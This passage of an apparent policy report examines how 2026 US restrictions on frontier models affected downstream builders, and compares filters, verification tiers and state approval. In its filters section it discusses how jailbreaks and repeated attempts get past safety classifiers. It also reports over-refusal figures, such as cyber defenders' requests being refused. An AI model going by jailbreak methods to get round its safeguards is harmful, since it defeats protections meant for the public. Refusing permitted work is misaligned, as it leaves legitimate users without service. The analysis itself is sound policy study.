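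An AI provider could face the same calculation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a start-up brings a provider $1,000 of profit a year before the $600 a year it costs to check and monitor the start-up. Each year there is also a 1 in 100,000 chance that someone misuses the start-up's access so badly that officials suspend the model, which would cost the provider $100 million. That risk costs the provider an average of $1,000 a year, so it loses $600 a year by keeping the start-up. A large company that brings in $100,000 of profit a year is worth keeping even if it is ten times as likely to cause a suspension.

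| | Start-up | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit before checks | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of checks | $600 | $600 |
| Chance of causing a suspension | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Average yearly cost of that risk | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| What the provider gains by keeping the customer | −$600 | $89,400 |

The provider therefore drops the safer customer. It would gain $300 a year by keeping a start-up with a tenth of the risk, but only if it could identify such start-ups cheaply. If it can't, it has a reason to refuse the whole group.

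Banking is the closest precedent because banks decide for themselves which customers to accept and are penalized for their mistakes. A chip exporter, by contrast, asks officials about a particular buyer, and a hospital company applies for its own approval. Anthropic has been in roughly the same position as the banks since 30 June 2026, because Commerce kept the right to reimpose its export controls. If one customer commits misconduct, Anthropic could lose its sales to all the others.

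In June, Anthropic cut off every Fable 5 user to exclude foreign nationals, because it could not tell which users were foreign nationals. There is no public evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI has since dropped small customers as a class. The forecast that they would do so is based on how banks behaved.

An API provider can read a request and refuse it without closing the customer's account, whereas a bank often sees only that money moved. The filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 works this way. If such filters are accurate, small customers pose less risk and providers have less reason to drop them.

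De-risking can affect businesses that have never dealt with the bank that made the decision. Large international banks hold accounts for smaller foreign ones, which use them to send payments abroad. *On the Global Retreat of Correspondent Banks* (Rice, von Peter and Boar, 2020) found that the number of banks providing this service fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, even though the value of payments rose. Banks withdrew most from countries with weak controls on illegal money, so some of the retreat was probably what regulators wanted.

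Borchert and colleagues, in *Broken Relationships*, followed what happened to companies in emerging Europe when their local bank lost such an account. The companies exported less, and extra sales at home replaced only part of the loss. Their total revenue and employment fell. A start-up's clients could similarly lose a service because of a decision about the start-up that they had no part in.

A dropped customer may have a legal claim against the supplier even when it has none against the state. In 2013 the British bank Barclays decided to close the accounts of many money-transfer companies. Dahabshiil, one of those companies, handled a large share of remittances to Somalia and argued that Barclays was abusing a dominant market position. The High Court in London ordered the bank to keep the account open until trial, and the two sides settled in 2014. A start-up that lost API access would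 find this argument harder to make while several providers sell comparable models. If all of them refused the same kind of customer for fear of the same penalty, the start-up would have no other supplier, but it might still struggle to show that any one provider was dominant.

### How the cases compare

| Regime | Who needed approval | Main result | Other explanations or contrary evidence | Nearest match in AI |
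|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip licences, 2025–26 | Chinese buyers, through the seller's application | Nvidia's shipments to China down 44% in a year | China promoted its own chips; Nvidia's total revenue doubled | Approval of named customers |
| Satellite controls, from 1999 | Each foreign sale | US market share down by about 30 percentage points | Better European rivals; few orders a year | Clients who avoid restricted suppliers |
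| Encryption controls, 1990s | Exports of strong encryption | 805 foreign products by 1999 | US browsers still led the world | Open-weight substitutes |
| Certificate-of-need laws | New health facilities | 30% fewer hospitals per person | Some evidence of fewer deaths; no rush of entry after repeal | Approval of start-ups |
| Anti-money-laundering rules | Nobody; banks answer for customers | 80% of border banks closed accounts over risk | Some of those customers were criminals | Providers that answer for misuse |

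The biggest difference between these cases and API access is how long the product lasts. A communications satellite works for about 15 years and a hospital for decades, so a supplier that loses one sale may wait a long time for another chance. GPT-5.6 was OpenAI's newest flagship for 69 days. A builder that misses one model can compete again when the next is released, and a customer that leaves a provider can return by changing a few lines of code and repeating its tests.

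Short product lives also make delay more harmful to both builders and providers. If every model were replaced as quickly as GPT-5.6, a start-up that had to wait three months for each release would always be selling a product built on an older model than its approved rivals had. Over several years, that could keep it out of the market as effectively as a permanent refusal.

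## Why do downstream builders treat revocable access as a supply-chain risk?

A builder can lose a frontier model in an evening and then need weeks to adapt its product to another. Few builders seem to have suffered serious harm in June 2026, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's older models remained available. But builders learned that they could lose a model even if they paid their bills, followed the provider's rules and had accounts with several cloud companies.

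### What does a builder put into one model?

Changing the model in a product can mean editing one line of code, but getting the product to work as well as before usually takes much longer. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports on an October survey by the technology news site VentureBeat of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of those surveyed, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a live AI system in the past year. Of that group, 70% said the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% said more than a month. Only 13% said it took almost no effort. For 45%, either performance fell and the company had to rework its software, or the company went back to the old model.

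These percentages may come from few respondents. Marshall's *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (2026) reports that 162 companies named their main platform for AI agents in the August round of VentureBeat's surveys. If the October round was about as large, roughly 76 respondents worked at companies that had replaced a model, and about ten of them found the switch almost effortless.

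The contract-drafting start-up described earlier would spend those weeks adapting its software to the replacement model. Its engineers would have to rewrite some of their prompts, the instructions that get the model to follow each law firm's style. They could reuse the test contracts they use to check drafts, but someone would have to study each failure. If the product is an agent, which carries out several steps by itself, they would also have to adapt its harness, the code that gives the model its instructions and controls which tools it can use. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the document-storage company Box, said that engineers tailor their software to the model they start with, and "a new model just maybe acts differently".

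When a builder switches models, it keeps its fine-tuning examples but has to pay for the training again. This is part of why PayPal decided to fine-tune less. Ren Zhang, its head of AI product, told a VentureBeat event that with each new model "you have to now fine-tune again".

Builders also have to redo reviews and renegotiate promises when they switch models. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check their customer commitments, data-handling limits, testing procedures and industry rules before sending work to a substitute model. For example, Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and it admits that this policy "carries real costs for us with customers". A start-up that had promised law firms that no outside company would store their contracts could not have adopted Fable 5 without changing that promise.

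### Hold-up

A firm that invests in something useful mainly with one supplier risks what economists call hold-up. The supplier can then demand better terms, because the firm would lose the investment if it left.

Suppose a start-up pays a provider $200,000 a year and could get an equally good model elsewhere for the same price. Before the start-up builds anything, the provider cannot charge more without losing the sale. Once the product is running, switching providers would cost $150,000. If the start-up looks only one year ahead, the provider could charge almost $350,000 before leaving became cheaper. If it looks two years ahead, it can spread the switching cost over both years, and the limit falls to $275,000 a year.

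Competition limits how far providers can exploit their existing customers. Providers mostly charge published prices, so raising them for existing customers would also deter new ones. Marshall reports that Anthropic cut the price of its Fable model by 20% in November.

In a survey of 1,000 executives for IBM Institute for Business Value's *The calculus of AI sovereignty*, 71% said it would be difficult to switch their main AI vendor or model. Of those who had switched or tried to, 75% found it difficult, citing the work of moving data, testing the new model, meeting legal requirements and removing technical dependencies. IBM sells products for managing several AI suppliers, so it benefits if customers worry about lock-in, but VentureBeat's respondents described similar difficulties.

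A builder whose model access a government can revoke is in much the same weak position as a company facing hold-up. This is not hold-up in the strict sense, because the government does not want the builder's money, so the builder can't solve the problem by offering to pay more.

The fear of losing access to a model can do harm even when nobody loses it. A cautious builder may adapt its product less closely to any single model, which makes the product easier to move to another model but less effective. Nobody has measured this effect. PayPal made a similar decision, but Zhang's reason was that new models keep arriving, not that access to the old one might be revoked.

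### Why didn't several clouds help?

Buying the same model through two clouds gives a builder some protection if one cloud fails, because the other runs the model on separate machines. This did not help on 12 June, because the government's order covered the model itself and Anthropic withdrew it everywhere.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had a script sending Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute, and its log shows when access ended. The model answered at 9:57 p.m. Eastern time, but the next request, at 9:59, failed with a message to use Opus 4.8. This was more than four and a half hours after Anthropic received the government's letter. A product that automatically sent failed requests to Opus might have lost only some quality, while one with no fallback model would have stopped working.

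Some businesses may depend on a model without knowing it, because a tool they bought runs on it. *Total Recall*, an analysis of the shutdown by the research firm Forrester, recommends asking software suppliers which AI models they use and whether they have tested a replacement. Only 9% of the executives in IBM's survey said they had an excellent understanding of their AI dependencies. In September, 27% of the companies that answered a question in VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight.

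### Other ways to lose a model

Technical failures are more common than government orders but usually end within hours. The executives in IBM's survey reported an average of six AI-related disruptions in two years, most often because of a vendor's service. 81% said a seven-day outage at their main AI vendor would have a severe or critical effect. Unlike the loss of Fable 5, such an outage would also cut off the vendor's older models.

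Providers also retire old models. According to *The Model You Depend on Can Be Switched Off*, a blog post by the AI services company C5i, the provider sets a date, names a successor and gives customers time to move. Moving still takes work because the successor rarely behaves in exactly the same way.

A provider can also cut off a particular customer for its own reasons. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew nearly all the Claude 3.x capacity it sold directly to Windsurf, a coding assistant that OpenAI was reportedly buying. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf's access to Claude*.

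Windsurf had less than a week's notice. *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which the coding company Cognition now hosts, describes Windsurf's response. Windsurf bought some capacity from other companies that ran Claude, but not enough for all its users. It therefore required users on its free plan to supply their own Anthropic key for the models, and it cut the rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to encourage people to use it. Paid users got direct access to a newer Claude model on 16 July. By then OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf had collapsed and Cognition had agreed to buy the company.

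Having several hosts helped Windsurf when Anthropic limited its direct sales to the company, because other hosts still ran the model. The same precaution did not help against the government's order a year later.

Anthropic's next cut-off applied to a whole class of customers. On 4 September 2025 it banned companies more than 50% owned by firms based in places where it does not sell, such as China. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that such companies could face legal pressure to share data with intelligence services, or could use Claude's answers to train competing models. The ban applies wherever the company operates, so a Singapore business with a Chinese parent lost access too. The new terms took effect the next day, according to the technology site Notebookcheck.

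Gergely, in *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?* (2026), reports that Anthropic banned some corporate accounts without notice in the spring of 2026. He suggests a shortage of computing capacity as one possible reason. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the company planned for tenfold growth but saw closer to 80-fold.

| Cause | Notice to customers | Duration | What customers could do |
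|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary outage | Usually none | Usually hours | Wait or use another host |
| Retirement of an old model | A date set in advance | Permanent | Move to the successor |
| Anthropic's limits on Windsurf, 2025 | Less than a week | About six weeks | Buy from other hosts or use rival models |
| Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned firms, 2025 | About a day | No end date | Use another provider |
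| US order on Fable 5, 2026 | None | 19 days | Use an older or rival model, or sue the government |

The government's order lasted less than half as long as Anthropic's restriction of Windsurf's access, so for a single builder it was not clearly worse. But the order cut off every customer's access to the model at once, for a reason unrelated to most of them, and Anthropic could not make exceptions.

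Customers got little compensation. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic let many paying subscribers spend up to half their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, after which they had to buy credits. TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* notes that this was less than the company had first offered. The arrangement was for subscribers to Anthropic's own apps, so it didn't help builders who paid by the token.

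### What is a fallback worth?

A builder can prepare for losing access to a model by keeping a second one tested and ready. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely the loss is and how much it would cost.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a builder has a 20% chance each year of losing its main model for 19 days. The interruption would cost it $20,000 of profit margin a day, or $380,000 in all, plus $150,000 to move to another model. The total is $530,000, so the expected cost is 20% of that, or $106,000 a year.

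If a fallback costs $60,000 a year and reduces the loss by 80%, it prevents an average of $84,800 in losses a year and is worth buying. If the chance of a loss is only 10%, the fallback prevents $42,400 and costs more than it saves. It breaks even when the chance of a loss is about 14%.

| Situation | Expected yearly loss | Average saving from the fallback | Result after paying $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
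| 20% chance of a loss | $106,000 | $84,800 | +$24,800 |
| 10% chance of a loss | $53,000 | $42,400 | −$17,600 |
| 20% chance, but the builder waits instead of moving | $76,000 | $60,800 | +$800 |
| 20% chance, and an older model saves three-quarters of the margin | $19,000 | $15,200 | −$44,800 |
| 20% chance, for a builder earning $2,000 a day | $37,600 | $30,080 | −$29,920 |

The first two rows assume the builder starts moving immediately but finishes too late to save any of the 19 days' margin. A builder that knew the model would return after 19 days might wait, as in the third row, and the fallback would then barely pay for itself, but in June nobody knew when Fable 5 would return. In the fourth row, the builder switches to an older model from the same provider at no cost, so a tested fallback is a waste of money.

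The last row matters most for competition. The smaller builder faces the same chance of losing access and the same cost of moving as its larger rival, but it has too little income at stake to justify paying for a fallback. The larger rival buys one, so when officials withdraw the model, it keeps most of its service running and can take customers from the smaller builder.

Builders can't work out the chance of a government cut-off from experience. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* describes the June order as the first time any government had blocked access to a model already in use. One event is consistent with a yearly risk of 20%, 10% or much less. A fallback also protects against cut-offs with other causes. A builder that estimates a 10% risk of a government cut-off and a separate 5% risk of an equally costly one by its provider has a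 combined risk of nearly 15%, which is just enough to justify spending the $60,000.

### What can builders do, and how well does it work?

**Routing among providers.** The advisory firm EisnerAmper recommends designing software so that changing providers is "a config change, not a rebuild". VentureBeat's survey suggests that switching is rarely that easy. A router can send requests to another model, but it doesn't make the product work well with that model. Varun Talwar, co-founder of the routing company Tetrate, said his customers try automatic model choice with one team first and make it the default only if the answers are as good and the costs are lower.

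A rival's model may also face restrictions, as OpenAI's did in June, and EisnerAmper notes that officials could use the same legal tool against any frontier developer. A router therefore protects builders best when at least one of its models is well below the capability level that worries officials.

Gartner advises companies to choose a substitute separately for each task rather than accept the provider's default. The contract-drafting start-up might send simple clauses to Opus 4.8 and suspend automated review of whole merger agreements until Fable 5 returned. Gartner says the fallback may be a person for tasks that only the best model can do.

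**Staying on an older model** requires no setup and worked in June, but it makes the product weaker. A writer at the hardware site ServeTheHome had a software project that Fable 5 was handling well, and it stopped "in its tracks" because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate. Gartner's *U.S. Export Control Restrictions on Anthropic Test Boards' Sovereign Strategy* asserts that returning to an earlier model from the same provider is "rarely sufficient" for critical work. It offers no figures, and Fable 5 was so new in June that hardly any company could have made critical work depend on it.

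Running an open-weight model protects a builder from an order to its provider, but the builder then has to pay for hardware and staff to run it, or rent machines from a host. Forrester recommends exploring models that run locally, but calls the urge to flee to a non-US provider "understandable and wrong". A Chinese provider, for example, would expose an American business to a different government. Forrester also suggests looking at foreign providers as backups, which is consistent with its warning if the builder keeps the foreign model in reserve.

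Gartner says most business contracts for AI were not written with a government suspension in mind. It tells companies to check their force majeure clauses, which excuse a party that fails to deliver because of events outside its control. A builder has to check its contracts with both its provider and its customers. If the provider's contract excuses it during a government ban but a start-up has promised law firms uninterrupted service, the start-up has to pay for a failure it could not prevent. It can reduce this risk by adding a similar clause to its customer contracts and by keeping the right to change models without asking each client. Neither step keeps the product working, and a large law firm may refuse both. Forrester adds that the law may forbid a provider to warn its customers, in which case a promise of notice would be worthless.

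**Screening staff by nationality.** The June order applied only to foreign nationals, so a company that could prove it had excluded them might keep access to a model in future. Greenberg Traurig suggests identifying which employees, contractors and offices could reach a restricted model. Forrester thinks Anthropic could have avoided a complete shutdown if it had been able to block foreign users and show that its customers could do the same.

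Screening helps an individual builder only if the provider has a system for accepting the builder's proof, which Anthropic lacked in June. Screening is also intrusive. The contract-drafting start-up would have to ask law firms about their lawyers' citizenship, and American employers must avoid breaking laws against citizenship discrimination. A company that moved foreign engineers to other work would lose some of their skills even if no further order came.

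### How many builders changed course after June?

No public survey answers this question directly. Several show that companies use more than one supplier or have recently changed models, but they do not connect either practice to the shutdown.

| Survey in 2026 | Respondents | Relevant result | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, February to April | 1,000 executives | 73% use at least two AI vendors | Took place before the shutdown |
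| EY, July | At least 500 US decision-makers | Most are reconsidering their approach because of token costs | Concerns cost, not lost access |
| VentureBeat, August | Large and medium-sized companies | The typical company runs three platforms for AI agents | Counts platforms, not models |
| VentureBeat, October | AI staff at companies with at least 100 employees | 47% replaced a model in the past year | Did not ask why |

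IBM's survey, which covered 16 countries and 17 industries, found that most companies already had several vendors before June, according to the trade magazine IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk*. The main reason was that different parts of a company had made separate choices, and deliberate protection against risk came last. A company whose three departments each use a different vendor may have no tested replacement in any of them.

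In the same survey, 72% of executives said they would accept 20% higher costs to keep several vendors if this gave them more strategic freedom. A builder that spends $300,000 a year on models would pay $60,000 more a year, the price of the fallback in the example above. But the question was hypothetical, and some executives might choose differently if they had to pay.

The surveys from after the shutdown suggest that other concerns were at least as important. *C-Suites Pivot from AI Adoption to Unlocking Value* (2026), a poll by the accounting and consulting firm EY, found that executives were worried about the rising cost of tokens. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reports that companies use several agent platforms partly to avoid lock-in and partly because they do not fully trust any one vendor's security controls. Price, security and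 fear of a shutdown are all reasons to use more suppliers, so a rise in the number of suppliers would not show which concern caused it.

Some anecdotal evidence suggests that builders responded to the June shutdown. IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?* reports that Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security, a security consultancy, said in July that the shutdown had created uncertainty and that "a lot of people" were now planning better. He did not say how many, and his company gains work when clients plan for such events. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S* reports that Arthur Rothrock, who runs Legion LegalTech, the start-up that sued over the order, worried that officials could do the same to another provider such as OpenAI. He did not say that Legion had changed how it builds its product.

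### Did most products need the newest model?

Many downstream builders probably did not treat revocable access as a supply-chain risk. Zhao's *AI商业模式遭冲击？* summarises a Financial Times report in which analysts and Anthropic investors attributed Fable 5's small share of Ramp customers' spending mainly to its high price and to older models being good enough for most work. By August, businesses were spending more on Opus 5, a cheaper model that Anthropic had released in late July. Miles Clements, a partner at the investment firm Accel, said that most people do not need to work at the frontier. Accel has invested almost $1 billion in Anthropic, so he had no obvious reason to play down its most expensive product.

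Some companies already divide their work this way. Upwork, a freelance marketplace, uses smaller, specially tuned models for repeated tasks such as matching people to jobs, and larger ones for open-ended work. A ban on the newest model would leave much of such a product unaffected.

Analysts in the same report said that customers' fear of another restriction had faded after Fable 5 returned, and that price and performance now mattered more. A builder that uses a cheap model for routine work has little reason to pay for protection against losing access to an expensive one. This fits the fourth row of the example, in which a fallback loses money.

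Low spending on Fable 5, however, does not prove that nobody needed it. Some customers may have wanted it but found it too expensive, and Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, said the data-retention rules also discouraged use. Products that compete on the hardest tasks, such as finding security flaws or completing long programming jobs, gain the most from a better model and lose the most when it disappears.

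A builder that stays one generation behind can't be sure how long that will protect it, because officials haven't published their criteria. If they kept to the Mythos-level threshold they described in June, then as models improve, even the cheap ones behind routine products would eventually cross it. Officials have since let stronger models go on general sale, so they may have raised the threshold or decided that better safeguards are enough.

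## Could the security aim be met with less harm to competition?

The United States could probably have got most of the security benefit in 2026 without approving ordinary customers one by one. A provider can sell a strong model widely if filters block dangerous requests, and it can check the identity of the few customers who need those requests answered. State approval is easiest to defend for organisations that want a model with almost no safeguards. Even for these organisations, published criteria, deadlines and appeals would reduce the harm to small firms.

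### The case for letting the state choose

A model that finds software flaws gives an advantage to whoever has it first. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human specialists. An attacker with such a model needs only one unrepaired flaw, while a defender has to find the flaw, repair it and get users to install the update. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, reports that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to repair on average, and installation takes longer. Defenders who get the model early can do some of this work before attackers have it.

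Providers can choose early users themselves, so supporters of state approval need to show what it would add. Officials may know from intelligence work that an applicant is a front for a foreign spy agency, but may be unable to tell the provider how they know. They could also notice when a customer that Anthropic has refused applies to OpenAI.

Providers also have less reason to be careful than society as a whole, because many victims of a cyberattack would be hospitals, banks and members of the public who have no contract with the provider. If only one company holds back its model, it may lose sales to less cautious rivals. A rule that applies to every provider removes that disadvantage.

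Approval can be worthwhile even if a serious attack is unlikely. If a limited preview costs businesses $20 million (an invented figure) and an attack would cause $1 billion of damage, the preview breaks even when it lowers the chance of an attack by two percentage points.

### Did the 2026 restrictions buy time?

Early access helped defenders find flaws. Anthropic counted at least 129,000 verified flaws from Project Glasswing between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The company thinks its figures are too low because it surveyed only some partners.

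Some partners repaired the flaws they found. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Repairs have been slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic's public dashboard shows that the company had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects by 2 November and knew of repairs for 629, or 12%. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

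In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Schneier objected in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release details. More details have since appeared, but outsiders still cannot check most of the repairs. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger marks only 217 individual flaws as fixed. Maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service.

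VulnCheck also tracked 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credits Anthropic with discovering, and found that attackers had used only two. Most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers, as VulnCheck suggests, but the count would also be low if maintainers had repaired them in time.

These figures mostly reflect Anthropic's own choice of customers, which began in April. The government's approvals started in late June, and its preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days. If repairs took the usual two weeks, an approved defender who found a serious flaw on the first day would still have been fixing it when the model went on general sale. The order of 12 June may even have slowed defenders, because it took Mythos 5 away from them for two weeks.

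There is no public evidence that either government measure prevented an attack. Officials may hold classified evidence, and prevented attacks are hard to observe. OpenAI could still add to the public evidence by publishing how many flaws its approved customers repaired during the preview.

Wide access to a weaker model also led to repairs. In about three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws through Claude Security. That is over three times the number of open-source repairs on the November dashboard. The comparison is rough, because companies can fix their own code faster than volunteers can respond to reports, and Anthropic did not say how serious the 2,100 flaws were. Still, it suggests that keeping a model from ordinary businesses can delay repairs as well as attacks.

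### Filters for everyone

Fable 5 shows how a provider can sell a strong model to everyone while blocking dangerous uses. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests and answers, and block those that look like harmful hacking work. Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless as well, and calls these a safety margin. A minor jailbreak lets a user get answers to requests in that margin, but doesn't unlock the dangerous abilities beyond it. The most serious kind, a universal jailbreak, unlocks many harmful abilities at once. Anthropic reported in June that government and private testers had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding one.

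Anthropic reports that Fable 5's new filter blocks over 99% of attempts using one known technique, but this is little evidence of how well it would block techniques nobody has discovered yet. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In practice, attempts are not independent, and a provider can close an account that keeps making them. Anthropic adds that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

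This caution also blocks harmless users' requests. If 100 of a million requests are dangerous, a filter that catches 99 of them and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest will stop about 5,000 harmless requests, or roughly 50 for every dangerous one it stops. The contract-drafting start-up would hardly notice, because its requests rarely resemble hacking, but a security start-up might find the model unusable. In a test reported in it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*, GPT-5.6 Sol with its normal safeguards answered only 1.5% of cybersecurity requests.

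Officials also have reason not to rely on a provider's word that its filters are good enough. Anthropic released Fable 5 only a week after it wrote that it knew of no developer with good enough safeguards for such a release. It had doubled its safeguards staff in the month before launch, so its change of position may have been justified. But CAISI also tested the safeguards and praised them, and its tests are better evidence than the company's own assessment.

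### Identity checks and tiers of access

Security companies need answers that filters block for everyone else, so a provider has to decide which companies to trust. Anthropic has offered three levels of access since October, all including recent Mythos models. The rules below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
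| Main use | Investigating attacks and checking flaws | Authorised test attacks | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Who reviews it | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, together with the US government |

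Defense Access, the tier with the easiest check to pass, gives users the least additional access. The Hacker News reports that in a test of 50 hacking tasks with Opus 5.5, the safeguards blocked all 50 for unverified users, 46 for users with Defense Access, and none for users with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards.

Small firms can see what Anthropic requires. For Red Team Access, a testing company can offer a recent public credit for finding a flaw, or a similar credential. Otherwise, it needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services and proof of recent work. These requirements cost money to meet and still exclude some new companies, but a founder can estimate the chance of approval before applying. A refused firm can reapply after seven days.

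A security company that wants to use this access for its clients must also get separate approval for each service or product. Anthropic accepts services in which the security company's staff use the model and give clients only finished work, as well as some limited defensive products. It does not yet accept products that let clients write their own prompts, so a start-up with such a product cannot get approval for it, however trustworthy the start-up is.

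In April, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, while OpenAI offered a less restricted model more widely, to users who passed its highest level of verification, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI later required identity checks, monitoring and physical security keys for its Daybreak programme. Verification does not always bring much practical benefit. In the test it-daily reported, the GPT-5.6 version in the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, answered about 2% of requests, barely more than the ordinary version. Many defenders had already complained about refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

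Private checks also give providers power over other companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security companies now compete partly on their access to models. Anthropic has a conflict of interest because some applicants compete with Claude Security. That product initially ran on models anyone could buy, but it has included Mythos 5 since August, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

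Established partners also have an advantage at the top tier. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the programme's home page, existing members move straight to Specialized Access, while new applicants face a long review.

### Classes of customer, or a wait for everyone

Officials could approve whole classes of customers, such as licensed hospitals or firms on a public register of security testers, instead of judging each company. Providers would then check only whether a customer belongs to an approved class. Start-ups in those classes would avoid a long review, and officials would have fewer chances to favour particular companies.

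Membership of the class has to be easy to check, as it is not for the foreign nationals covered by the Commerce Department's June order. Officials can also favour established firms through how they define the class, for example by requiring ten years in business.

A fixed delay for everyone would remove the need to choose between customers. An earlier draft of Trump's June order would have given officials 90 days with a model instead of 30, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). But defenders could not use the delay to find and repair flaws if they had to wait too, and giving some of them early access would require someone to choose which ones.

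The June order does not say how long those defenders can have exclusive access to the model. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* warns that trusted partners could keep privileged access indefinitely. The Brennan Center adds that it is unclear what happens if officials have not finished testing after 30 days. Testing could easily take longer than that, because one of the agencies responsible for setting up the tests has lost a third of its staff. A fixed date for general sale, which officials could postpone only by publishing a reason, would deal with both problems.

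| Measure | Security | Delay for customers | Cost to small firms | Room for favouritism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State approval of each customer | Can use secret intelligence | No published limit in 2026 | High if they must prepare an application and wait | High while criteria are secret |
| Provider checks and tiers | Good if identity checks are reliable | Two days to several weeks | Moderate | Some, because providers may compete with applicants |
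| Filters for everyone | Strong against known techniques, never perfect | None once the model is on sale | Low for most, high for security firms | Low |
| Approval of a class | Depends on checking membership | Short for members | Low for members | Mainly in how officials define the class |
| Fixed delay for everyone | Allows testing but not early repairs | The same for all | Usually low if the delay is short | Low, unless some customers get early access |

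Filters combined with tiers seem best for most customers. State approval is most useful at Anthropic's top tier, where a mistake could do serious harm and there are few enough applicants for officials to examine closely. Requiring it for a general-purpose model like GPT-5.6 affects far more businesses, most of which have no interest in hacking.

### What would better procedures fix?

Published criteria would let a firm estimate its chances of approval before spending money on an application. Officials could keep their model tests classified and still publish rules on foreign ownership, account security and permitted uses.

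**Deadlines** would help start-ups decide when to invest. As the earlier worked example showed, a start-up risks much less if it can wait for a decision before investing, but it can plan for the wait only if it knows roughly how long the wait will be. If a missed deadline meant automatic approval, officials could not refuse a company by ignoring it. But an overloaded office might then approve a dangerous customer by default, so officials should be able to extend the deadline once if they explain why.

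If officials gave **written reasons** for refusing a firm, the firm would learn what to change, and unequal treatment of similar companies would be easier to spot. Officials would sometimes have to leave out intelligence sources, which would make the reasons less useful.

**An appeal** to someone who did not make the original decision could correct errors, such as officials confusing two companies with similar names. It would work much better if officials also gave written reasons, because a firm cannot easily dispute an unexplained decision. A refused customer currently has no clear right to an appeal or to written reasons.

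Notice and a wind-down period would protect builders that have already invested. Judging by VentureBeat's October survey, most companies, though not all, could move to another model within 30 days.

Officials would object that notice gives hackers time to use a model before it is withdrawn. They could cut off suspicious accounts immediately and let other customers continue with stricter filters. Such filters would not always be ready at short notice. Anthropic, for example, needed about two weeks to produce its new filter in June.

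### What companies, advocates and Congress propose

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House on 23 July, contains many of these protections, but mostly for developers. It would let the commerce secretary restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). For a cyberattack, this generally means a foreseeable risk that a single incident would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is right, Commerce would have struggled to justify its June order under that standard.

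The secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step if the danger were too immediate. A first order would lapse within 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it based on new findings. Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it.

Courts could not review a first order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. An 18-day shutdown like the one in June could therefore begin and end without a judge examining whether the facts justified it.

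The bill would also allow restrictions on "particular persons or categories of persons", so Commerce could use it to exclude customers. But only the developer would have a right to notice, a hearing and a decision within 14 days on a request to lift the order. A customer such as Legion LegalTech would have no formal part in these steps.

The bill has other gaps. It would make emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but officials might avoid this limit by giving a different reason or persuading a company to accept voluntary restrictions. The bill also excludes any model trained with 10²⁶ or fewer computing operations, even one that is very good at hacking. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action after the bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and Congress is not known to have passed it since.

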